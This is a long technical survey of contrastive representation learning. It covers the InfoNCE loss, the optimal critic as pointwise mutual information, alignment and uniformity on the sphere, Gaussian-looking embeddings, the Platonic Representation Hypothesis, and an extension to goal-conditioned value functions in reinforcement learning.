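# What the theory of contrastive learning says about the geometry of representations, and whether it extends to value functions

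## Contrastive learning and what is meant by the geometry of a representation

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network turns each observation, such as a photograph or a second of speech, into a vector of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that related observations get similar vectors and unrelated observations get dissimilar ones. The vectors are also useful for tasks the network was not trained on, such as recognising breeds of dog, and they often reflect structure in the data that the training signal did not specify. Since about 2020, theorists have proved results about why this happens and which assumptions it requires.

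The network is usually called the encoder, written $f$. It maps an observation $x$ to a vector $f(x)$, called the representation, or embedding, of $x$. Two observations that belong together form a positive pair, and someone has to decide which ones do. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) paired two random crops of the same photograph, after distorting the colours of each crop and blurring it. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) paired a stretch of speech with the sound that followed it by up to 120 milliseconds. Frames of one video can also form positive pairs, as can an image and its caption.

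A negative is an observation that the method draws independently of the first one, for contrast. It can still be similar to the first, since a second photograph of the same breed can turn up as a negative by chance. For each crop, Chen and colleagues used all the other crops in the training batch except its partner as negatives, rather than drawing negatives separately, so a batch of 8,192 photographs supplied 16,382 negatives per pair.

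### The loss, term by term

The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced. For an observation $x$ (the anchor), its partner $x^+$ and $M$ negatives $x_1^-,\dots,x_M^-$, a common form is

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right].$$

The inner product $f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ is a score for how well the two observations go together. A function that scores pairs this way is called a critic. Most image methods rescale every embedding to length 1, so the embeddings lie on a sphere and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Dividing by $\tau$ and exponentiating turns each score into a positive weight. The fraction is the true partner's share of the total weight, and we can read this share as the probability of picking the partner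 from $M+1$ candidates. The negative logarithm is small when that probability is close to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pairs and negatives. An encoder that gives every observation the same vector does no better than guessing, so its loss is $\log(M+1)$.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a difference in score counts. If the partner scores 0.9 and a negative scores 0.1, the partner gets about 2.2 times the weight of the negative at $\tau=1$. At $\tau=0.1$ it gets almost 3,000 times the weight, so only the few negatives with scores close to the partner's still matter.

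The loss falls when the score of the positive pair rises, which pulls partners together, or when the scores of the negatives fall, which pushes everything else apart. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, named the resulting properties alignment (partners lie close together) and uniformity (the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere). The score that minimizes the loss measures how much more often two observations occur as a pair than they would by chance.

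### Avoiding collapse without negatives

Without the push, an encoder can trivially make all partners agree perfectly by mapping every observation to the same point. This is called collapse. Some methods prevent it without negatives. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) keeps the pull between partners and adds two penalties. One keeps the spread of each coordinate over a batch above a threshold, and the other drives the correlations between coordinates towards zero. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the embedding of one view from the embedding of another. According to *MM-LeJEPA* (2026), they usually guard against collapse by using a slowly moving average of the encoder to produce the targets and letting no gradient flow through them.

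*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaced such devices with one penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. The penalty is sound in the limit but weaker in practice. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) used gradient descent to build batches of 256 vectors confined to 32 of 64 dimensions, and the statistical test behind the penalty accepted 90% of them as having the intended Gaussian distribution.

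### The linear probe

To find out what an encoder has learned, researchers usually freeze it and fit a linear model on top. This is the linear probe. If the rows of a matrix $Z$ are the embeddings of $N$ observations and $y$ holds their labels, the least-squares version of the probe is

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta \|y-Z\beta\|^2+\lambda\|\beta\|^2,$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ discourages large coefficients. The labels enter only here, so a good score on new observations means that the encoder had already laid out the relevant information in a simple form. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% this way, level with a standard network trained on the labels from the start, though their own encoder was four times as wide. Balestriero and LeCun reported 79% in 2025 with a different architecture.

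A linear probe measures how much information a linear classifier can extract from a representation, which can be less than the representation contains. When van den Oord and colleagues probed their speech encoder for 41 speech sounds, a linear classifier got 64.6% right. A classifier with one hidden layer got 72.5% right from the same vectors, close to the 74.6% of a fully supervised network.

Success at the contrastive task does not guarantee a good probe score either. With embeddings of length 1 and $\tau=0.1$, Chen and colleagues' encoder picked the right partner 87.8% of the time and had a probe score of 64.4%. When they dropped the length constraint and set $\tau=100$, its accuracy at picking the right partner rose to 92.1%, but its probe score fell to 57.0%. An explanation of why representations are useful therefore has to cover how the vectors are arranged, as well as the fact that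 they solve the task.

### Which geometry

People often say that these vectors reflect the geometry of the data. The phrase doesn't specify which geometry they mean or how much of it the vectors preserve.

The geometry of a representation differs from the geometry of raw pixels, in which the distance between two images may not reflect how far an object has moved. In a video of a small red ball on a white table, shot from above, moving the ball by its own width changes two ball-shaped patches of the image, the one it left and the one it now covers. Moving it ten times as far also changes two ball-shaped patches, so the pixel distance is no larger.

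The same images can produce different geometries depending on how positive pairs are chosen. If positive pairs are neighbouring video frames, the ball's positions in the two frames are always close, so position is very useful for identifying the partner, and nearby positions get similar vectors. If positive pairs are random crops of one frame, the ball's position in the picture changes between crops, so vectors that ignore position are better for identifying the partner.

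Chen and colleagues had this problem with photographs. Crops of one photograph mostly share their colours, and a colour histogram is enough to tell photographs apart, so a network trained only on crops can solve the task while learning little about objects. Stronger colour distortion removed this shortcut and raised probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, though it slightly lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels. In another experiment, they added random quarter-turns to the distortions and trained a small network to identify which of the four orientations an image had from its embedding. The small network was right 25.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Training had removed orientation from the embedding because it paired views of the same photograph regardless of their orientation.

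(From a layer slightly earlier in the network the same test gave 67.6%. For this reason practitioners often discard the last layers after training and keep the earlier vectors. Theorems about the loss describe the vectors that enter the loss, so there is a gap here between what the theory covers and what people use.)

In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) analyse contrastive learning in terms of the distribution of partners given an anchor. Their analysis applies whether that distribution comes from image distortions, closeness in time or two sensors recording one scene. They also object to the common account that contrastive learning "removes nuisance factors", because it doesn't specify which factors are nuisances. The choice of pairs determines which factors are nuisances, and a factor that is irrelevant to one task may be necessary for another.

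### Four claims about how much survives

Even with the pairing rule fixed, "reflects the geometry" can mean at least four things, and a result that supports one of them may not be evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that classes form clusters. Suppose the table sometimes holds a red ball and sometimes a blue one, and the encoder maps the red images to one cluster and the blue images to another. Wang and Isola point out that on a sphere this is enough for a linear probe, because a tight cluster occupies a cap and a hyperplane can separate a cap from the rest of the sphere. Two images can belong to the same cluster without being a plausible positive pair. Haochen, in *Understanding Deep Learning with Unlabeled Data*, gives the example of two photographs of French bulldogs. No crop or blur turns one into the other, but a chain of possible bulldog pictures connects them in small steps,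 each of which is a plausible positive pair. Few such chains lead from bulldogs to cruise ships. The claim doesn't describe how images are arranged within a cluster, so an encoder that sent every red ball to one point and every blue ball to another would satisfy it.

A stronger claim is that the representation preserves neighbourhoods on the data manifold. Each image of the red ball has many thousands of pixel values, but the ball's two coordinates on the table determine them all. The possible images therefore form a two-dimensional sheet in the space of pixel values, and such a sheet is called a data manifold. The representation preserves neighbourhoods if points close together on the sheet stay close and distant points do not end up in the same place. The encoder may still bend the sheet or stretch one corner to ten times its size. This ranking of the claims is rough, because preserving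 neighbourhoods does not ensure that a linear probe works. For example, two classes can lie on nested rings that no flat boundary can separate.

The next claim is that the representation preserves distances up to rescaling. A 20-centimetre move anywhere on the table then shifts the vector twice as far as a 10-centimetre move. Many losses do not guarantee this even at their optimum. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows this for JEPAs with a short argument. Suppose an encoder $f$ and a predictor $p$ achieve zero error, so that $p(f(x))=f(x')$ for every pair. Take any invertible matrix $A$, and replace the encoder by $Af$ and the predictor by $z\mapsto A\,p(A^{-1}z)$. The new prediction is $A\,p(f(x))=Af(x')$, so the error is still zero. But $A$ may squash a square table into a thin parallelogram. This preserves neighbourhoods and everything that an unpenalised linear probe can read off, but not distances.

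The strongest of the four claims is that the encoder recovers the latent variables, the hidden quantities that generated the observation, up to a rotation. Write $z$ for the latent variables (here the ball's position) and $x=g(z)$ for the image they produce. Then $f(g(z))=c\,Rz$ for some constant $c$ and some rotation $R$, possibly combined with a reflection. The encoder has inverted $g$ up to this transformation without being told the ball's position. A coordinate of the embedding may still mix the ball's horizontal and vertical positions. Recovering each variable separately is a further goal, which *DSReg* (2026) pursues, but the mixing does not hurt a linear probe. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) points out that evaluating an encoder with a linear probe implicitly tests whether the latent variables are a linear function of the embedding.

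Recovering latent variables from the distances between them can take only a short argument. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) includes one in its proof for latent variables on a sphere. The paper first shows that, under its assumptions about how pairs arise, the best encoder preserves inner products between latent vectors up to a constant factor. It then shows that any smooth map with this property is a rescaled rotation, with or without a reflection. But the argument requires the preserved distances to be straight-line distances between latent variables. If a wall stood across the table and distance were measured by how far the ball must roll to get around it, two points directly across the wall from each other could be far apart, and no rotation of the ball's coordinates would reproduce that distance.

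A high probe score on class labels supports the claim about clusters and little else. If a linear probe predicts the latent variables themselves, that supports the claim that the representation recovers them up to a linear map, though this map could still distort every distance.

### From images to value

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, such as the position of a robot arm, and takes an action $a$, after which the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions according to its policy $\pi$, which usually gives a probability for each action in each state. It receives rewards along the way, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, for example, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The value of a state, or of an action in a state, is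 the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it follows $\pi$ from there. A goal-conditioned value function also takes a goal $g$ as input and measures how well the policy reaches that goal. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward at each step as the probability of being at the goal one step later, times $1-\gamma$, so a high value means that the agent is likely to be at the goal soon or often.

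A goal-conditioned value function scores a pair, as does a contrastive critic. Eysenbach and colleagues paired a state and action with a later state from the same trajectory, and proved that with the right distribution of delays, the optimal critic encodes a goal-conditioned value function. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) applies InfoNCE itself to goal-reaching agents. The second question is therefore whether the reasoning that explains clusters, manifolds and recovered variables also covers representations that encode value.

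This theory does not automatically extend to value functions. Wang and Isola assume that a pair is equally likely in either order, which holds for two crops of a photograph but not for states ordered in time, such as a glass before and after it hits the floor. The designer also no longer fixes how pairs are drawn, because they come from trajectories that change as the agent's policy changes. Finally, a correct value does not determine the vectors used to compute it. Eysenbach and colleagues use one encoder $\phi$ for state and action and another, $\psi$, for the goal, with $\phi^\top\psi$ as the score. Multiplying $\phi$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and $\psi$ by the transpose of $A^{-1}$ leaves every score unchanged but can change the distances among the encoded states almost arbitrarily.

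## What the best solution of a contrastive loss contains

InfoNCE depends on the vectors only through the scores of pairs, so we can first minimize it over every possible critic $f(x,x')$, where $f$ is any function of two observations and includes the temperature. The minimizer is the logarithm of the density ratio, up to a term that the loss does not determine. Whether vectors can produce those scores is a separate problem.

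### Deriving the optimal critic

Let $p(x,x')$ be the probability that $x$ and $x'$ come up as a positive pair, and $p(x)$ the probability of drawing $x$ on its own. InfoNCE is a guessing game in which the partner comes from $p(x'\mid x)$ and the $M$ negatives come from $p(x')$. If candidate $i$ is the partner, the probability of drawing this set of candidates is $p(x_i\mid x)\prod_{j\neq i}p(x_j)$. Every candidate is equally likely to be the partner in advance, so Bayes' rule gives

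$$P(i\text{ is the partner})=\frac{p(x_i\mid x)\prod_{j\neq i}p(x_j)}{\sum_k p(x_k\mid x)\prod_{j\neq k}p(x_j)}=\frac{r(x,x_i)}{\sum_k r(x,x_k)},\qquad r(x,x')=\frac{p(x,x')}{p(x)\,p(x')}.$$

The second step divides the numerator and denominator by the product of all the $p(x_j)$. The function $r$ is the density ratio, which is above 1 for pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance.

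The critic gives candidate $i$ the probability $e^{f(x,x_i)}/\sum_k e^{f(x,x_k)}$, and the loss, an average negative log-probability, is smallest when these probabilities equal the true ones. So $e^{f(x,x_i)}$ must be proportional to $r(x,x_i)$ across the candidates. The factor of proportionality cancels in the fraction, so it can differ from one anchor to the next. Taking logarithms,

$$f^*(x,x')=\log r(x,x')+c(x),$$

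where $c$ can be any function of the anchor. Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026), in *ViSA*, use the result in this form for robots that learn to reach goals. The logarithm of $r$ is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair.

The free term $c(x)$ does not affect how the critic ranks candidates for one anchor, but it makes scores from different anchors incomparable. If the critic assigns a score of 3 to one anchor and its partner and a score of 2 to another anchor and its partner, the first pair is not necessarily more closely related.

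The symmetrised loss, a common variant analysed in *Inference via Interpolation* (Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues, 2024), removes this freedom. It adds a second game, in which the critic is used to identify the anchor from its partner. By the same argument as before, the best critic for this game is $\log r(x,x')+c'(x')$, so a critic that is optimal in both games must satisfy $c(x)=c'(x')$ for every pair that can occur. Since $c$ depends only on $x$ and $c'$ only on $x'$, both equal a single constant, as long as possible pairs link all the observations, directly or through others.

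Sharing one encoder between the two observations has the same effect. The score $f(x)^\top f(x')$ is then symmetric in $x$ and $x'$, and if the density ratio is also symmetric, $c(x)$ must equal $c(x')$. Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, prove a version of this for a finite set of samples. The designer specifies a positive similarity $w_{ij}$ for each pair of samples, and the best symmetric score is $\log w_{ij}$ plus the same constant for every pair.

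The average PMI over positive pairs is the mutual information $I$ between an observation and its partner, and $\log(M+1)-\mathcal{L}$ is a lower bound on $I$. Descriptions of InfoNCE as maximizing mutual information are based on this bound and leave out the geometry of the representations. Vock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which performance on later tasks depended strongly on the architecture and the estimator, so high mutual information did not explain that performance.

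### Four views of two animals

To illustrate the optimal critic, suppose the data consist of four views, two of a dog and two of a cat. An ordered pair has probability 0.12 if it contains the same view twice, 0.09 if it contains different views of the same animal, and 0.02 if it contains views of different animals. Each view then has total probability $0.12+0.09+0.02+0.02=0.25$, and two independent draws would produce any given pair with probability $0.25\times0.25=0.0625$.

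| Pair | Joint probability | Probability by chance | Density ratio | PMI (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A view with itself | 0.12 | 0.0625 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| The two views of one animal | 0.09 | 0.0625 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| A dog view and a cat view | 0.02 | 0.0625 | 0.32 | −1.14 |

If the PMI values are treated as similarities, each view is most similar to itself, nearly as similar to the other view of the same animal, and much less similar to the views of the other animal. The optimal critic reproduces this grouping without animal labels because the pairing probabilities already contain it. If the anchor is one dog view and the candidates are the other dog view and a cat view, the optimal critic assigns the dog view a probability of $1.44/(1.44+0.32)$, about 82%. No critic can do better, because dog and cat views are sometimes paired.

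Vectors can reproduce these scores exactly, with the dog views at $(0.908,\pm0.379,0)$ and the cat views at $(-0.908,0,\pm0.379)$. The inner products are 0.968 for a view with itself, 0.680 for the two views of one animal and −0.824 across animals. Each equals the PMI plus 0.315, which is the free constant. The first coordinate separates dogs from cats, the second separates the two dog views, and the third separates the two cat views.

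### Word embeddings

Researchers found this result for language before images. In 2013, word2vec learned a vector for each word by training a classifier to distinguish words that occur near each other in text from randomly chosen ones. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that this training, at its optimum, factorises a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values.

The argument is short. For each real pair of a word $w$ and a nearby word $v$, the method draws $k$ random pairs. Real occurrences of the pair $(w,v)$ then have weight $p(w,v)$ and random ones have weight $k\,p(w)p(v)$. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is

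$$\frac{p(w,v)}{p(w,v)+k\,p(w)\,p(v)}.$$

The classifier computes this probability by applying the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ to the inner product $s$ of the two word vectors. Solving for $s$ gives the PMI of the pair minus $\log k$. The number of random pairs, $k$, fixes this constant, whereas InfoNCE leaves it free.

Researchers can check this result for words by counting, because a vocabulary is finite and each word occurs many times. They cannot do the same for photographs, since each one usually occurs only once in a data set. An image encoder must estimate the density ratio of two new photographs by generalising from others, which the derivation above does not cover. Theorists later explained why word vectors solve analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" by assuming that the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution and that text follows a random walk among them.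 Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues make similar assumptions for time series.

### Why vectors cannot match every density ratio

The derivation allowed the critic to be any function. In practice, the critic is an inner product or a distance between vectors of limited dimension, which restricts the scores it can produce.

The inner products of $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions form a table of rank at most $d$, meaning that $d$ of its rows determine all the others. The four views need three dimensions. In two dimensions, no arrangement gives the right scores, whatever constant we add, so the encoder can only approximate them and the loss stays above its minimum. A large photograph collection could require far more dimensions than the 2,048 of a typical image network.

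Giving every vector length 1 restricts the critic further. All scores then lie between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$, so the PMI values it can represent span a range of at most $2/\tau$. Every observation also has the same score with itself, $1/\tau$. But suppose one photograph is half as common as another, and each is equally likely to be paired with itself once drawn. The rarer photograph's PMI with itself is then higher by $\log 2$, a difference the critic cannot represent.

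The temperature also affects the angles. In the four-view example, vectors of length 1 can match the PMI at any temperature up to about 1.03. At $\tau=0.1$, a view's score with itself is 10, so the added constant has to be 9.35. The cosine is then 0.97 between the two dog views and 0.82 between a dog view and a cat view, an angle of 35 degrees. This requires a fourth dimension, in which all four vectors have the same large component. The scores differ by as much as before, but someone looking only at the angles would think that dogs and cats were similar.

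Vock and colleagues give general conditions for an exact match. Suppose the critic is minus the squared distance between embeddings, and the designer sets the similarity of each pair to $w_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}}$. The loss reaches its lower bound only if

$$\|z_i-z_j\|^2=d_{ij}+c\quad\text{for all }i\neq j,$$

so the encoder has to find points with prescribed distances, as a surveyor does when drawing a map from a list of distances between towns. If there are enough samples and the rank of the table $d_{ij}$ is low enough, an exact solution exists only when the $d_{ij}$ are themselves squared distances between points in a space of at most the embedding's dimension. The solution is then unique up to rotations, reflections and shifts. For cosine scores, the points must also fit on a sphere of radius at most $1/\sqrt{2\tau}$.

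This means that some losses in use can't reach their lower bound. The y-Aware loss, for example, treats two samples as similar when their values of a numerical label, such as age, are close, and it scores embeddings by their cosine. Ages lie on a line, and a sphere in one dimension has only two points, so the loss can't reach its lower bound with three or more different ages. With a squared distance instead of the cosine, the optimal embedding is the label itself, padded with zeros. Whether an exact solution exists can therefore depend on the choice of critic, even when the target similarities stay the same.

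Pairs that never occur have a density ratio of 0 and a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can produce. Crops of two different photographs are normally such a pair. Vock and colleagues study this case using class labels, where samples in the same class count as positive pairs and samples from different classes have similarity zero. With a squared-distance critic, arrangements with very different shapes come arbitrarily close to the lower bound on the loss. With a cosine critic, there is one best arrangement, in which each class shrinks to a point, but the angle between two classes depends on how many samples each has. Replacing the zeros with a small similarity $\varepsilon$ removes this dependence. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\tau=0.1$, the cosine between any two classes is $1+\tau\log\varepsilon$, or 0.54.

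### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

PMI depends on how often things occur together, which may be the same whether a camera or a writer records them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different architectures, training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The paper describes a representation by its kernel, the table of inner products between the embeddings of all inputs. Convergence means that the kernels of different networks become more alike. The paper's project page suggests that the networks converge to an embedding "in which similarity equals pointwise mutual information".

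The argument from PMI to convergence assumes that every event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and that different events produce different images and different sentences. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. The image pair and the sentence pair therefore have equal density ratios, so the best image critic and the best text critic assign the same similarities, up to a constant.

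This argument needs strong premises. Images and sentences must carry the same information, but Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch could convey the shape of an object but not its colour. "Occurring together" must also mean the same thing for both networks. An encoder trained on random crops and one trained on neighbouring video frames have different density ratios, so even perfect training would give them different kernels. Finally, the networks must learn PMI, which the derivation above shows only for contrastive losses.

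In the 2024 paper, Huh and colleagues measured how much two networks agree by comparing nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the $k$ inputs with the closest embeddings in each network and computed the share that the two lists had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a set of 19 transfer tasks agreed more with each other. The researchers then gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and compared neighbours again. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. The scores were still low, between about 0.05 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours.

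Huh and colleagues offer several reasons why networks might converge. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for every task. Larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists.

The main objection concerns measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that making networks deeper or wider can raise similarity scores without any real increase in agreement. One reason is that researchers often compare many pairs of layers and combine the results, and deeper networks have more pairs that can match by chance. The paper corrects for this with a permutation test, which randomly re-pairs the inputs to measure how high a score chance alone produces and counts only the excess as agreement.

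After this correction, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), measures that compare whole kernels, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), largely lost their upward trend with model size, but measures that compare lists of neighbours kept it. The distances to those neighbours did not show the same alignment. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern between video and language models and propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on local neighbourhoods.

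*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* accepts these findings but argues that they have more than one interpretation. CKA is a global measure that uses the sizes of similarities, while the neighbour measures are local and use only the identities of the neighbours. Convergence could therefore be limited to small neighbourhoods, or it could extend further but concern relations instead of distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) applies the distinction between relations and distances to the original hypothesis. A common kernel implies that the distance between each pair of embeddings is the same across models, and agreement about neighbours does not test that.

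Other critics accept the convergence but question its explanation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations align "overwhelming", yet finds no consensus on what they align to. It adds that the models alone are unlikely to explain the alignment, because embeddings also depend on the models' inputs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, since models could also share spurious correlations. It finds it easier to defend the more modest claim that models approach a shared statistical description of whatever generates their data.

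The evidence that remains after the permutation test is weaker than the PMI argument predicts. Differences in pairing rules, limited dimension, or the fact that many of the networks did not train on a contrastive loss could explain the gap. A difference in temperature would not, because CKA ignores the overall scale of a kernel and any constant added to all its entries. Two encoders that matched the same PMI exactly at different temperatures would therefore have a CKA of 1. Of the four meanings of "reflects the geometry" in the previous section, the remaining evidence concerns neighbourhoods, not distances.

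### Alignment and uniformity

PMI gives the best scores, while Wang and Isola's analysis describes what the loss does to the vectors as the number of negatives grows without limit.

Write $u$ for the embedding of the anchor, $v$ for the embedding of its partner and $u_i^-$ for the embeddings of the negatives, all of length 1. Taking the logarithm of the fraction in InfoNCE and subtracting $\log M$ gives

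$$\mathcal{L}-\log M=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{u^\top v}{\tau}+\log\left(\frac{e^{u^\top v/\tau}}{M}+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M e^{u^\top u_i^-/\tau}\right)\right].$$

The partner's own term inside the logarithm is at most $e^{1/\tau}/M$, so it vanishes as $M$ grows. The average over the negatives approaches its expected value. In the limit,

$$\mathcal{L}-\log M\;\longrightarrow\;-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[u^\top v\big]+\mathbb{E}_{u}\log\mathbb{E}_{u'}\,e^{u^\top u'/\tau},$$

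where $u'$ is the embedding of an independent observation. The first term is the alignment term, and it is lowest when partners have identical embeddings. The second is the uniformity term. It does not depend on which observations form pairs, and Wang and Isola proved that it is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly.

The inner average estimates the density of embeddings around $u$, since embeddings near $u$ contribute a lot and distant ones contribute little, as in a smoothed histogram. The uniformity term is therefore the average log density of the embeddings, which estimates their negative entropy. Lowering it raises the entropy, and the uniform distribution has the highest entropy on a sphere.

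The two terms can conflict. Zaliaduonis and colleagues interpret the whole limit as a cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the distribution the encoder implies. An encoder that matches the true distribution exactly is optimal, even if it does not cover the sphere evenly.

In the four-view example at $\tau=0.1$, an encoder that puts both dogs at one point and both cats at the opposite point spreads the embeddings well for two clusters, but its limiting loss is about 2.5. An encoder that maps all four views to one point has a loss of 0. The exact PMI solution, with dogs and cats only 35 degrees apart, has a loss of −0.26, which is minus the mutual information and the lowest possible value. A dog is paired with a cat in 16% of the pairs here, so placing dogs and cats opposite each other raises the loss sharply at this temperature. With ordinary photographs, crops of different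 pictures almost never form pairs, so the loss favours an even spread more strongly.

Betser, Gofer and colleagues (2026), in *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution*, derive a limit on how far partners can align. Let $\eta^2$ be the largest share of the variance of any function of a view that the underlying photograph determines. It is 1 if the distortions lose nothing and 0 if they destroy everything. Two views of one photograph are independent once we fix the photograph, so they can agree only through what the photograph determines. Adding this up over the coordinates of the embedding gives

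$$\mathbb{E}[u^\top v]\le\eta^2+(1-\eta^2)\,\|m\|^2,$$

where $m$ is the average embedding. For embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, $m=0$ and the average cosine between partners is at most $\eta^2$. In the four-view example $\eta^2=0.68$ (the second-largest eigenvalue of the table after we divide it by 0.25). Putting the dogs and cats at opposite points reaches this limit, since $0.84-0.16=0.68$. To exceed it, the encoder has to move the average embedding away from zero, as the PMI solution at $\tau=0.1$ does.

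Wang and Isola also tested their two properties in experiments. They measured alignment by the average distance between partners and uniformity by the logarithm of the average of $e^{-t\|u-u'\|^2}$ over independent pairs, with $t$ a positive constant. Among many image and text encoders, those that scored well on both measures tended to do better on later tasks. Training directly on the two measures, without InfoNCE, worked as well as contrastive learning or better. These 2020 experiments made the two measures a standard way to diagnose encoders. However, they show a correlation, and an encoder can be perfectly aligned and uniform while mixing up the classes.

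### Why the coordinates look Gaussian

If the embeddings cover a high-dimensional sphere evenly, each single coordinate has a distribution close to a Gaussian. To see this, draw $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers $g=(g_1,\dots,g_d)$ and divide the vector by its length. The direction of $g$ favours no part of the sphere, so $u=g/\|g\|$ is uniform. Its first coordinate, multiplied by $\sqrt d$, is

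$$\sqrt d\,u_1=g_1\cdot\frac{\sqrt d}{\|g\|}.$$

The squared length $\|g\|^2$ is a sum of $d$ independent terms that each average 1, so $\|g\|$ is close to $\sqrt d$. With $d=512$ it typically differs from $\sqrt d$ by about 3%. The fraction $\sqrt d/\|g\|$ is then nearly 1, and $\sqrt d\,u_1$ is nearly the Gaussian number $g_1$. The same argument works for any fixed number of coordinates, but it needs $d$ to be large. On the unit sphere in three dimensions, each coordinate is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so its distribution is flat rather than bell-shaped.

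To connect this fact to InfoNCE, Betser and colleagues have to show that the embeddings become uniform. In one argument, they assume that the alignment of partners reaches a plateau during training. With the alignment term fixed, only the uniformity term is left to minimize, and the uniform distribution minimizes it. This argument does not account for the conflict between the two terms, which in the four-view example produced an optimum far from uniform.

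Their other argument avoids the plateau by adding a small penalty that favours high entropy and short vectors. The required strength of the penalty shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. But the argument assumes that, in high dimensions, uniform embeddings can come arbitrarily close to the alignment limit $\eta^2$. This is demanding, because a uniform embedding spreads its variance equally over $d$ uncorrelated coordinates, and nearly all of them would have to survive the distortions about as well as the single best feature does. In the four-view example, the feature that separates dogs from cats reaches 0.68, while the features that separate two views of one animal reach only 0.12.

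The experiments support the Gaussian description better than the assumptions might suggest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, Betser and colleagues trained the same network once with labels and once with InfoNCE, then applied a standard test of normality to each coordinate. After contrastive training 96.1% of the coordinates passed, compared with 6.2% after training with labels. The lengths of the vectors before rescaling also varied less, with a standard deviation of 9% of the mean instead of 50%. In another experiment the inputs were sparse vectors of zeros and ones, and the share of coordinates that passed rose from 30% before training to 97% after 100 rounds. Since no invertible map turns such data into a continuous Gaussian, the encoder could not have been recovering Gaussian latent variables.

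Large pretrained models gave similar results. At least 94% of coordinates passed for CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and for DINO, an image model trained without labels. Neither was trained with exactly the loss in the theorem, so the Gaussian shape may not be specific to InfoNCE. The tests examine one coordinate at a time, which is weaker than testing whether all the coordinates are jointly Gaussian.

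A different critic leads to a Gaussian more directly. Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues score pairs by minus half the squared distance and limit only the average squared length of the vectors, instead of forcing each to have length 1. The uniformity term still estimates negative entropy, and the distribution with the highest entropy for a given average squared length is a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. They treat the claim that trained encoders produce this distribution as an assumption with some theoretical support, since the alignment term can again pull the embeddings away from the highest entropy.

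*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows that if embeddings are Gaussian, the uniformity term depends only on covariances, and that a Gaussian version of this term favours coordinates that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training on this simplified loss gave almost the same results as training on InfoNCE.

The simplification depends on the embeddings being Gaussian. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) proves that matching means and covariances cannot control InfoNCE's uniformity term in general. For example, in 128 dimensions, embeddings split equally among the 256 points where the coordinate axes meet the sphere have zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, as uniformly distributed embeddings do. Yet at $\tau=0.1$ their uniformity term is about 4.5, compared with 0.4 for the uniform distribution. A penalty on covariances alone, like those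 in VICReg, has the same value for both distributions.

A distribution can pass every coordinate test and still contain separate groups. Betser and colleagues note that their theorems describe only the overall distribution, so classes may form well-separated clusters even when the embeddings as a whole look approximately Gaussian.

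## Clusters and manifolds in the graph of positive pairs

An encoder can mix up the classes despite perfect alignment and uniformity. For example, it could map all views of each photograph to a single point and place these points at random on the sphere. With enough photographs, the points cover the sphere evenly, but a photograph's position has nothing to do with its class. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, prove that with $K$ equally common classes, classification accuracy on this encoder is at most $1/K$ plus a term that vanishes as the number of photographs grows.

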